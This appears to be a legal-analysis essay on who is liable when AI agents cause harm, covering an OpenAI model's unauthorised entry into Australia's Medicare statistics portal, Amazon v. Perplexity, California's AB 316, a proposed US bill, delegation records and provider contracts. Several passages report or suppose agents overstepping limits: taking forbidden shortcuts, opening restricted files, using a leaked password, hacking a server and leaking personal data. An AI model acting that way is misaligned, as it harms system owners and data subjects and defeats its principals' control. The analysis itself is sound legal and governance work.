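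The requirement of intent protects people who deserve protection. Without it, a hobbyist whose coding agent got into a bank's test server could be prosecuted for something she never imagined. But it also protects a company with thousands of agents, full logs and a long list of earlier incidents.

Regulators have other options that depend less on anyone's state of mind. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told a panel in October 2026 that the commission's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could apply, and that the target would be the company's conduct rather than the model (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

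### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into a non-public part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It was researching public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model had trouble finding the figures, took unauthorised steps, and opened internal files and statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

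OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing a publicly available address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public later that month. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, saying "We should have handled our responsibilities better" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

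In each earlier failure of automation, a user's carelessness could explain at least part of what happened. McGee was looking for his phone, and Amazon blamed whoever had misconfigured its access controls. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI built the model, set the task and ran the agent in its own training and evaluation environment, so it was the developer, deployer and user. It could not argue that a customer had ignored the manual or chosen unsafe permissions. Some of its engineers may have been careless, but an employer is normally liable to outsiders for its employees' carelessness at work.

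This left Australia's own security as the only other thing to criticise. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon told the inquiry the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. A defendant could use that to argue that fault was shared, but the argument would be unattractive here because Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

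*Attribution* would be a claimant's smallest problem, because OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own and did not suggest that the agent itself should be held responsible. But an apology does not establish a legal wrong, and the Australian government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

*Negligence* would depend heavily on what OpenAI knew by 18 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A claimant's better argument is that AI researchers had long known that systems take forbidden shortcuts to reach their goals, so anyone who connected an agent to the internet needed to prevent it from taking them. A May attack on RubyGems, a registry of shared software, is weaker evidence. Independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, but a later discovery doesn't show what the company knew in June, and Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI was still investigating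 the link.

The government would also have to prove damage. It can count the cost of investigating as damage, but common-law courts are cautious about negligence claims for purely financial loss, and nobody has shown that exposing the statistics harmed any patient.

A *product liability* claim under the EU directive would fail even if the portal had belonged to a European government, because the model was unreleased, a government is not a natural person, and the files were used for official work.

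*Criminal law* also depends on knowledge. Under Australia's Criminal Code, accessing restricted data is an offence only if the defendant intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. The Code lets prosecutors attribute fault to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. But Parliament wrote that rule with employees' conduct in mind, so a court would first have to decide whether it extends to a software agent's actions.

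The delay is easier to judge than the intrusion. By August, people at OpenAI knew that their agent had entered a government system, and they chose to wait. Kwon said they had wanted to understand the facts first. The delay followed directly from their decision, with no autonomous system in between, so it is easy to identify people who knew and could have acted. Whether the delay broke any law is a separate question. Australia was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

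Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this monitoring had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to a different hack within 48 hours. In a future negligence case, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that such monitoring was impractical.

### An agent that shops for its user

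An agent acting for an outside user raises a different question, because the user may be entitled to visit the site the agent visits. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon, which had not agreed to this, sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

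Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon mainly had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information from it. The district court thought Amazon likely to succeed, because a customer's permission to use her account did not give Perplexity Amazon's permission.

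On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside. Judge Smith's (2026) opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* depended on who accessed Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that, on the facts before the court, it was the user and not the AI tool. If Perplexity did not access the computers, the lack of permission no longer mattered for this claim.

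The court relied on the fact that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs the user's direction as well as those instructions. One could also conclude from the same facts that Perplexity itself accesses the site, since its servers determine where the assistant clicks.

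The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, and the panel noted the limits of its holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court. The panel's reasoning works well for a customer who sends an AI assistant to find batteries on Amazon, because she chose the site, has an account, and could have done the shopping herself.

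It does little to help OpenAI with the Medicare portal, because no customer had directed the agent there and so the access could not be attributed to one. If access is attributed to whoever directs an agent, the obvious candidate here is OpenAI, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the intrusion.

An intermediate case is a user who makes a harmless request that the agent fulfills by breaking into a system. Suppose a woman asks her assistant for the cheapest printer, and it uses a leaked password to open a shop's staff-discount page. It would be harsh to say that she accessed the page, because she didn't choose the shop or know about the password. The intent requirement should protect her from a hacking charge. But a rule that always attributed access to the user would still shift responsibility from the company that designed the assistant to the user, who saw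 the least of what it did.

### California's bar on "the AI did it"

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The bill's sponsor presented it as a guardrail that would hold up as the technology evolves, in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

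The law does not make anyone automatically liable. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* shows that a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". In the boiler case, the landlord could not defend itself by saying that the agent cancelled the contract on its own, but it could still argue that an inspection would have missed the leak, that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, or that the developer should bear most of the fault.

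AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still make a similar argument about foreseeability. A good lawyer will say that her client tested the agent for six months and had no reason to expect what it did. That is a legitimate argument, even though the agent's autonomy is the reason the behaviour was unexpected. The effect of AB 316 is that a defendant must explain what it knew and did instead of relying on the agent's autonomy alone.

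The law may also affect how juries divide fault. In *Benavides*, the jury could assign 67% to a driver who was not a defendant. If an AI system is neither a person nor an entity, a California jury has no basis for assigning it a percentage and must divide the full 100% among people and organisations. That seems to be the natural reading, though a court could still have to rule on it.

A California lawsuit may test some of these points. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over its agents' intrusions under the state's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, arguing that the company cannot escape liability by claiming that "an AI did it". AB 316 supports that argument, but it doesn't satisfy the computer-access law's knowledge requirement. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points to the technical report it published and the model it held back.

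### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to change what prosecutors and claimants have to prove about hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for those who run agents and those who build them:

| | When the party would be liable |
|---|---|
| Operator | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
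| Developer | It knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |

Under the bill, developers could face criminal as well as civil liability. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an operator or developer from committing or attempting a hacking offence. As of 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as one that Congress might or might not pass. Its prospects are uncertain partly because President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

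The bill would replace the hardest element to prove against developers with a much easier one. Leading AI companies test their models for hacking skill, so they would nearly always know that a capable agent could hack. The trial would then be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence case. That is the right question when the claim is for money, but prison is a severe penalty for someone who only "had reason to know". Several experts on Rieke's panel also warned against assuming that a developer has a criminal state of mind because its agent broke the law. Congress could keep the developer's civil liability as it is and require at least recklessness for a conviction.

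The operator's half has a different problem, because recklessness is a state of mind and an agent may not have one. Hawley's own description more clearly applies recklessness to the user. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Courts have plenty of experience judging whether a person was reckless but none judging whether software was, and a statute that made them try would lead to years of argument.

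The bill could not make anyone criminally liable for the Medicare intrusion, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. If a similar event happened after the bill passed, prosecutors could focus on how OpenAI had confined and monitored the agent, without having to show that someone there meant it to enter the portal.

### Borrowed intent and the owner of the dog

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, who works on AI and law, propose behavioural factors that a court could use to treat an agent's conduct as intentional. A human or a company would bear the legal consequences.

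This approach is most appealing when an agent's records look like those of a person with a plan. If the Medicare agent's logs showed it searching public pages, meeting a barrier, and then comparing ways around it, calling the result an accident would be strange, even if nobody at OpenAI wanted that result. Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds of their own. In the United States, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

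That precedent only partly supports the proposal. When a company is guilty because of its employee, a person intended the crime. With an AI agent, the court would base the company's guilt on an intention that no human had. This is acceptable if the court orders the company to pay for the damage, because otherwise the victim pays. It is harder to defend if a company that took every sensible precaution gets a criminal record.

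Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, compares AI agents to dogs. A dog acts on its own, sometimes unpredictably, and can hurt strangers. Courts hold its owner liable without asking whether the dog had a guilty mind.

Dog law also offers a choice of rules. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner is liable without further proof of carelessness if she knew or had reason to know that her dog was dangerous. People sometimes say this gives every dog one free bite. Kajunju's argument about repeated hacks follows the same pattern, with the first incident as the free bite. Many American states now make owners liable for the first bite too. A legislature could choose either rule for agents, and the stricter one would spare claimants from arguing over what a company could have foreseen.

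The comparison with dogs is least accurate about knowledge and control. A dog's bite is a warning about that dog, while one agent's intrusion is a warning about every copy of the same model. A dog's breeder cannot retrain it after the sale, but a developer can often update an agent on thousands of customers' computers overnight. If lawmakers held only the "owner" liable, the candle company would be liable even for faults that only the software firm could fix. This makes no difference in the Medicare portal case, because OpenAI built, trained and ran the agent itself.

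Gervais and Nay's approach would matter most for offences and penalties that require intent, while the dog rule would be simpler for compensating victims. Neither makes the agent a legal person, and there are good reasons not to. Legal personhood works for a company because it has money to pay a judgment and managers who will try to avoid the next one. An agent has only the money somebody gives it. If agents could be sued in their own names, the argument that failed for Air Canada would succeed, and a developer might give each agent $100 and tell victims to collect from that.

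### Who pays for the boxes

The candle company's agent paid $4,800 to a fraudster who cannot be found. Most of the legal routes lead nowhere:

| Route | Who might use it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The customer whose candles ship late | She can hold the candle company to its promise, whoever or whatever chose the supplier |
| Contract with the supplier | The candle company | It is entitled to its money back but has nobody to collect from |
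| EU product liability | The candle company, if it were in Europe | No claim, because it is a business and lost only money |
| Hacking law, including the Hawley–Murphy bill | Prosecutors | No case against the two firms, because the agent used an account it had permission to use |
| Treating the agent's conduct as intentional | The candle company | Little help, because the agent meant to pay for boxes, not to fund a fraud |
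| The dog rule | The candle company | No help, because the owner of the dog is the one it bit |

The honest box maker who did not get the order has no claim on any of these grounds, because nobody owed it the business. A negligence claim against the employee would also fail, because asking for boxes was not careless.

The remaining possibility is that the software firm was negligent. The candle company would argue that fake suppliers are a familiar danger and that a purchasing agent should check whether a seller has any trading history. In California, AB 316 would bar the firm from arguing in its defense that the agent chose the supplier autonomously. But the firm could still reply that the managers let the agent pay unknown sellers without approval, when they could have limited it to a list of approved suppliers.

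Suppose a jury assigned 40% of the fault to the software firm and 60% to the candle company. Under pure comparative negligence, which California uses, the candle company would recover 40% of $4,800, or $1,920. Under Florida's rule, which bars a claimant who is more than half at fault, it would recover nothing, and in either state a lawyer would cost more than the company recovered.

The claim might not reach a jury. American courts often dismiss negligence claims between businesses with a contract between them when the only loss is financial, reasoning that the businesses could have used the contract to decide who bears that risk. Unless the software firm agreed to cover such losses, the candle company will probably bear the full $4,800.

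## Dividing duties between developer, deployer and user

The candle company had its best chance to protect itself before the agent placed any orders. It could have specified in writing what the agent was allowed to do and who would supervise it. It could also have read its contract with the software firm, which probably determined how much the company could recover if something went wrong.

### A delegation record for the purchasing agent

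Delegating to an agent means giving it a task and the authority to act. Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that the law should put less weight on whether a human is nominally in the loop and more on who delegated the authority. They want organisations to define that authority in advance and to divide responsibility explicitly when several parties are involved.

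A *delegation record* is a written statement of those choices. The table compares what the candle company had decided by the day of the fraud with a fuller record, in which the owner puts Ruth, a manager, in charge of the agent.

| Part of the delegation | On the day of the fraud | In a fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the authority | Nobody signed anything | The proprietor signs, and the grant expires after six months |
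| Scope | Any goods from any supplier | Packaging only, with no loans and no cancelled contracts |
| Spending limit | $5,000 an order | $5,000 an order and $10,000 a week |
| What needs approval | Orders above $5,000 | Also the first order from any new supplier, which stays unpaid until the employee approves it |
| When the agent must ask | Nothing specified | When a request is unclear or the offers conflict with it |
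| What the log contains | Payments | The request, the offers compared, each approval, what the approver saw and how long she had |
| Who can revoke the authority | Nothing specified | Ruth or the employee can suspend the agent, but only the proprietor can restart it |
| Named owner | Nobody | Ruth, with two hours a week to read the log and a deputy for her holidays |

The weekly limit covers a risk that the company's original rule missed. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should buy 10 chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. Each purchase is far below $5,000, so a limit on single orders would let the agent spend $100,000 instead of $1,000. The weekly limit would stop it after 100 chairs.

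The payment system can enforce the approval rule by blocking payments to new suppliers, but the duty to ask depends on the agent's judgement. The company should therefore cover as many of its concerns as it can with approval rules.

The person who supervises an agent may lack the power to switch it off. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, for example, the administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace may be able to suspend users and, in the Enterprise version, see logs of what users did. If the administrator works in another department, the record should include her name and how to reach her at night.

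Suppose another order goes wrong three months later. The record would help with some of the questions that follow:

| Later question | Can the company answer it from the record? |
|---|---|
| Was the agent allowed to place this order? | Yes |
| Who allowed it to place orders of this kind? | Yes |
| Did anyone approve this one, and what did she see? | Yes, if the log is complete |
| Why did the agent choose this supplier? | Only in part, because the reasons an agent gives may not be what determined its choice |
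| Did the approver understand the order? | No, though a very short time would show that she can't have checked it |
| Were the limits reasonable? | No, that depends on how common fraud is and what other limits would have cost |
| Who has to compensate an outsider? | No, that is a question of law |

A record of the original arrangement would have shown that the agent was allowed to pay $4,800 to a stranger. It would have been useful mainly before the fraud, because whoever filled in the approvals row would have had to decide how to handle new suppliers.

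### Proof that an agent may act

A record in the candle company's files doesn't help a box maker who receives an order from an agent and wonders whether anyone authorised it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the agent carry proof. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. Their scheme uses three digital tokens:

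1. One identifies the person who delegates.
2. One identifies the agent and describes it.
3. A delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. The person signs it cryptographically, so others can detect a forged or altered copy.

The box maker's website would verify the signature, check that the token was still valid and compare the order with the limits. It could reject a $6,000 order from an agent authorized to spend only $5,000. If the order were disputed, an investigator could trace it to the person who granted the authority. An autonomy certificate, by contrast, would describe how an agent behaves, whoever is using it.

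Authenticated delegation would not have prevented the fraud. The agent had the authority to place the $4,800 order. The tokens would have proved the candle company's identity to the supplier, but the company needed proof of the supplier's identity.

The scheme could, however, change who ought to pay when an agent exceeds its limits. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, a security vendor's collection of contract terms, quotes a term from the American bank Chase that holds a deployer responsible for an agent's errors even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". This is understandable while a bank cannot see those limits. If the bank could read a $5,000 limit in the token and processed a $50,000 payment anyway, it would have had the last chance to prevent the loss, and its term would be much harder to defend.

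### When one agent delegates to another

South and colleagues concentrate on proving who authorised an agent and for what. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also covers whether the agent suits the task, who monitors it, and what happens when it passes part of the task on.

The purchasing agent might hire a vetting agent run by another firm, which hires a third agent to search company registers. The third agent confuses two firms with similar names and reports that the fraudster has traded for 20 years. The vetting agent passes this on, and the purchasing agent pays. Artzt and deVadoss warn of this pattern, in which later agents treat an early mistake as fact and act on it before anyone reviews the whole chain.

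The DeepMind paper proposes several protections:

- An agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. Otherwise it should divide the task into parts that someone can verify.
- It should pass on only the permissions that the next agent needs, and never more than it has itself.
- Each agent should check the work of the one it hired and send a signed confirmation back up the chain.
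- At set points, called "liability firebreaks", an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask a human to renew its authority.

Restricting permissions is the most dependable of these measures because software can enforce it. The agent that searches registers would have no access to the bank account, even if it made a mistake. Signed confirmations are weaker because every agent in the chain may have relied on the same mistaken search. Errors also accumulate. If each of four agents passes on correct information 95% of the time and nobody corrects the errors, the final result is right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

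The firebreaks depend on a human institution, because an agent can "accept responsibility" only if the company that runs it has agreed to pay. Stopping to ask a human gives that person real control, but if a chain stops often, they will have the same problem as the wholesaler's employee with 4,000 orders a day.

### Singapore's division of duties

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It is voluntary guidance and has four parts. Organisations should assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and give end users the information and training they need. To make people accountable, it divides the work among groups inside and outside the organisation:

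| Group | Main duties | At the candle company |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders | Set the goals, the permitted uses and the approach to governance | Decide whether the agent may pay strangers at all |
| Product team | Design, test and monitor the agent and its controls | Set the approval rules and try them on a fake supplier |
| Security team | Set security requirements and test against attacks | Restrict what the agent can do with the bank account |
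| Employees who use the agent | Use it responsibly and follow the organisation's rules | Make clear requests and report strange orders |
| Outside developers and suppliers | Meet the obligations that their contracts give them | Explain the agent's limits and fix its faults |

This division gives the employee the fewest duties, which is fitting because she controls little. Under the framework, organisations should also decide when a person must approve an action, especially one that is risky or hard to undo, and check that this oversight works. The framework suits a bank better than the candle company, where Ruth may have to do the work of both the product and security teams. A small customer also has little power to negotiate an outside supplier's duties.

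IMDA then convened a working group of lawyers and technologists, which published a discussion paper on liability in May 2026. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, by the chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency, retells the paper's example of a personal assistant agent whose user wants a place in a class. Although nobody told it to hack anything, the agent hacks a server and leaks other people's personal information, and people lose money.

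Behind such an agent there may be a company that built the model, one that built the tools around it, a platform, a cloud host, a business that deployed it and a user. The Business Times writes, "Each controls a slice, none controls all of it." The people whose data leaked are outside this chain. A negligence claim would be even harder for them than for the tenant with the leaking boiler, because the model's developer has never heard of the server's owner and the cause could be the user's instruction, the deployer's safety rules or the model's training.

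One answer is to make certain parties pay for harm regardless of fault. If testing reduces accidents, companies would still have a reason to test, because at the same payment per leak, a company whose agents cause two leaks a year would pay less than one whose agents cause ten. The Business Times therefore overstates the problem when it argues that the incentive to test would disappear because a company that tested its agent thoroughly would have the same exposure as one that released it half-finished. The objection is stronger when victims cannot trace a leak to the company that caused it, or when the party that has to pay could not have done the testing.

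### What the providers' contracts assign

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its Claude models, including software firms that build products on them. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must evaluate whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using or sharing them. Anthropic does not promise that the outputs are accurate. With some exceptions, each side's liability to the other is limited to the customer's fees for the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and the cost of substitute goods.

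The duty to evaluate outputs suits a chatbot better than an agent. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter can read it before sending it, but no one can review a purchasing agent's order before it is placed unless the software firm or the candle company adds a review step.

The main exceptions to the cap are indemnities, which are promises to defend the other side against an outsider's claim and pay what a court awards. Anthropic indemnifies customers against claims that their authorised, paid use of its services infringes intellectual property, including claims over the data Anthropic used for training. Anthropic controls this risk better than its customers do. In return, customers must defend Anthropic against claims related to the data they supply or to uses that break its usage policy.

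That policy has become stricter. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) reports that the new version took effect on 12 November 2026 and requires human oversight of high-impact decisions, and that a company with a chatbot built on Claude may have to answer for its users' conduct. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that high-risk uses, particularly in health, law and finance, require a human with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. A company that leaves out this person could break the policy and, if an outsider then sues Anthropic, owe Anthropic an uncapped indemnity. The contract gives deployers a financial reason to arrange oversight, though they might feel safe with only a token reviewer.

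OpenAI puts the customer's duty more bluntly. Its *Business Terms* (2023) made customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", and the Services Agreement it was using in June 2025 kept those words. It has since issued business terms dated January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. A May 2026 version of its separate Service Terms, which ConductAtlas also quotes, makes users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps", which connect ChatGPT to other software. That wording leaves room for dispute when the agent, not the user, chose the action.

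On 9 November 2026, Dickinson Wright reported that a major AI provider's updated terms made business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The wording matches terms Meta had proposed for businesses using its products. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, these made customers responsible for "any and all risks" of its AI features and the resulting content. The terms were not in force, however, because Meta had already paused them, as reported in *Meta pauses planned terms updates, keeps existing rules in place* (The Express Tribune, 6 November 2026) and *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026). The objections listed in *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* (Manic, 2026) concern Meta's plan to crawl businesses' websites, so the pause does not show that Meta has changed its mind about responsibility.

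A clause like Meta's is easiest to defend when the customer decides how to use the AI and can check the result. It is hard to defend when it makes an advertiser answer for edits that the advertiser neither requested nor saw. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) describes such a situation, in which advertising agencies complained that Meta's tools had added AI images, translations and links to ads without the agencies having opted in.

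According to Reworked, the major providers of AI to businesses disclaim the accuracy of outputs and typically cap damages at 12 months' fees. Loyal Agents, a project that surveyed the terms of four consumer products, proposes that providers voluntarily accept duties such as loyalty, care and asking for confirmation.

### What a contract cannot do to an outsider

The candle company's contract is with the software firm, not with the underlying model's developer. If the company pays the firm $100 a month and the firm has copied the usual cap, the company can recover at most $1,200 of the $4,800. It might try to avoid the cap by arguing that the firm was grossly negligent, as Mayer Brown suggests the buyer of the 1,000 chairs could, but that is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

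The cap has no effect on people who never agreed to it. For example, the agent might buy cheap wicks from an untested supplier, and one of the candles might set fire to the home of a woman who received it as a gift. She would have a good claim against the candle company for her $30,000 of damage. The software firm's terms call the company solely responsible for the agent, but they would not affect her claim, because she signed nothing and so gave up no rights.

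The contract matters only after she has won:

| What the contract provides | The woman receives | The candle company bears | The software firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's liability is capped at $1,200 | $30,000 | At least $28,800 | At most $1,200 |
| The firm indemnifies the company in full | $30,000 | Nothing | $30,000 |

She might sue the software firm instead, if she can show that it was at fault. An indemnity clause could require the candle company to reimburse the firm, but if the candle company went bankrupt, the firm would still have to pay her and might not get the money back.

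A business that deploys an AI assistant can face costs from both its customers and its technology provider. National Law Review describes a company whose Meta-powered assistant misstates its refund policy on WhatsApp. The company may face the customer's claim and also have to defend Meta under Meta's Business AI Terms. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) warns businesses not to assume that their technology provider is responsible for inaccurate output.

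A company can also sign away its own claims against an AI developer. In November 2026, OpenAI revised the terms of its new ChatGPT Business Hub after lawyers objected to how many claims businesses would give up. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that a business now releases OpenAI from claims arising from its own "Business Agent", a chatbot for that business. The business cannot give up the claims of a stranger whom the chatbot harms.

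### The worker who did not choose the arrangement

Contracts and frameworks usually treat the deployer as a single party, but the person who supervises an agent is often not the person who decided how much it could do. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) start from this problem in *From Tool to Agent*, pointing out that work on autonomy and delegation, including South and colleagues' scheme, mostly deals with an agent and its immediate user.

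They interviewed 16 workers in the United States, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers then compared who made each decision, who could change it, who had to explain it and who suffered if it went wrong. They found three roles for the AI:

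| Role of the AI | Example | What the worker had to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software flags an anomaly on a scan and a radiologist decides | Her own decision |
| Arbiter | Software refuses a loan and a banker tells the customer | A decision that the software made |
| Manager | Software assigns staff to stations or recommends a candidate | Following the software, or justifying a departure from it |

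Lee and colleagues call the problem *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which a worker remains accountable for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved partly or wholly to the AI. It was clearest among the bankers, who often didn't know the answer when customers asked why they had been refused. One loan officer had seen two applicants in very similar situations get opposite answers. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought the refusals missed something important, but the system gave them little opportunity to add the context.

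Workers whose AI acted as a manager had to explain themselves much more when they departed from its output than when they followed it. A recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The pressure to comply was sometimes reasonable. A supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work.

The workers' accounts show that an organisation can leave someone answerable for a decision after taking away their power to make it. The study had sixteen volunteers, so it cannot show how common this is. Most of their systems underwrote loans, scheduled shifts or supported diagnoses rather than acting through a browser or a bank account, and the study did not measure who had chosen each system's level of autonomy.

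Lee and colleagues want organisations to ask, before deploying an AI system, where it will sit in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its outputs, and what that person will need. For the candle company, this means adding a column to the delegation record to show who chose each rule. The employee approves orders from new suppliers, but the managers decided how many she would see in a day and what would appear on her screen.

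### Records that only find a culprit

A detailed record can make the employee's position worse. Suppose she approves a fraudulent order, and the log shows her name, the time and the seven seconds she spent on it, but not her managers' decision to give her 4,000 orders that day. An investigator would find strong evidence against her and none against them. The company would have created a moral crumple zone, in which she takes the blame for a failure that her managers helped cause.

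But having no record would not protect her. Her name would still be on the account, and she would have to rely on her colleagues' memories to show that someone else had set the limits. After the original $4,800 order, her best defence would have been a signed page showing that the managers let the agent pay new suppliers without approval. Bankers like those in Lee and colleagues' study would benefit from a similar record, such as a note that they had objected to a refusal and could not change it.

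Whether a record is fair depends on whose decisions it covers and who can read it. The candle company should log changes to the agent's limits, and the reasons for them, as carefully as it logs approvals. It should record the employee's workload next to her decisions and let her keep a copy. If she has to explain why she rejected an order, the managers should have to explain why they kept a rule she had warned them about. More logging also means more surveillance of her work, so the company should collect only what it would need to judge an order.

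Ruth's control has to come from the arrangement that the record describes, not from any of this. The company can check that each person named in its record has the information, authority and time to stop a bad order. Ruth has all three as long as she can read the log, suspend the agent and spend two hours a week on the job. If the proprietor later needs those two hours for something else, he should also take her name off the record or limit the agent to what she still has time to supervise.
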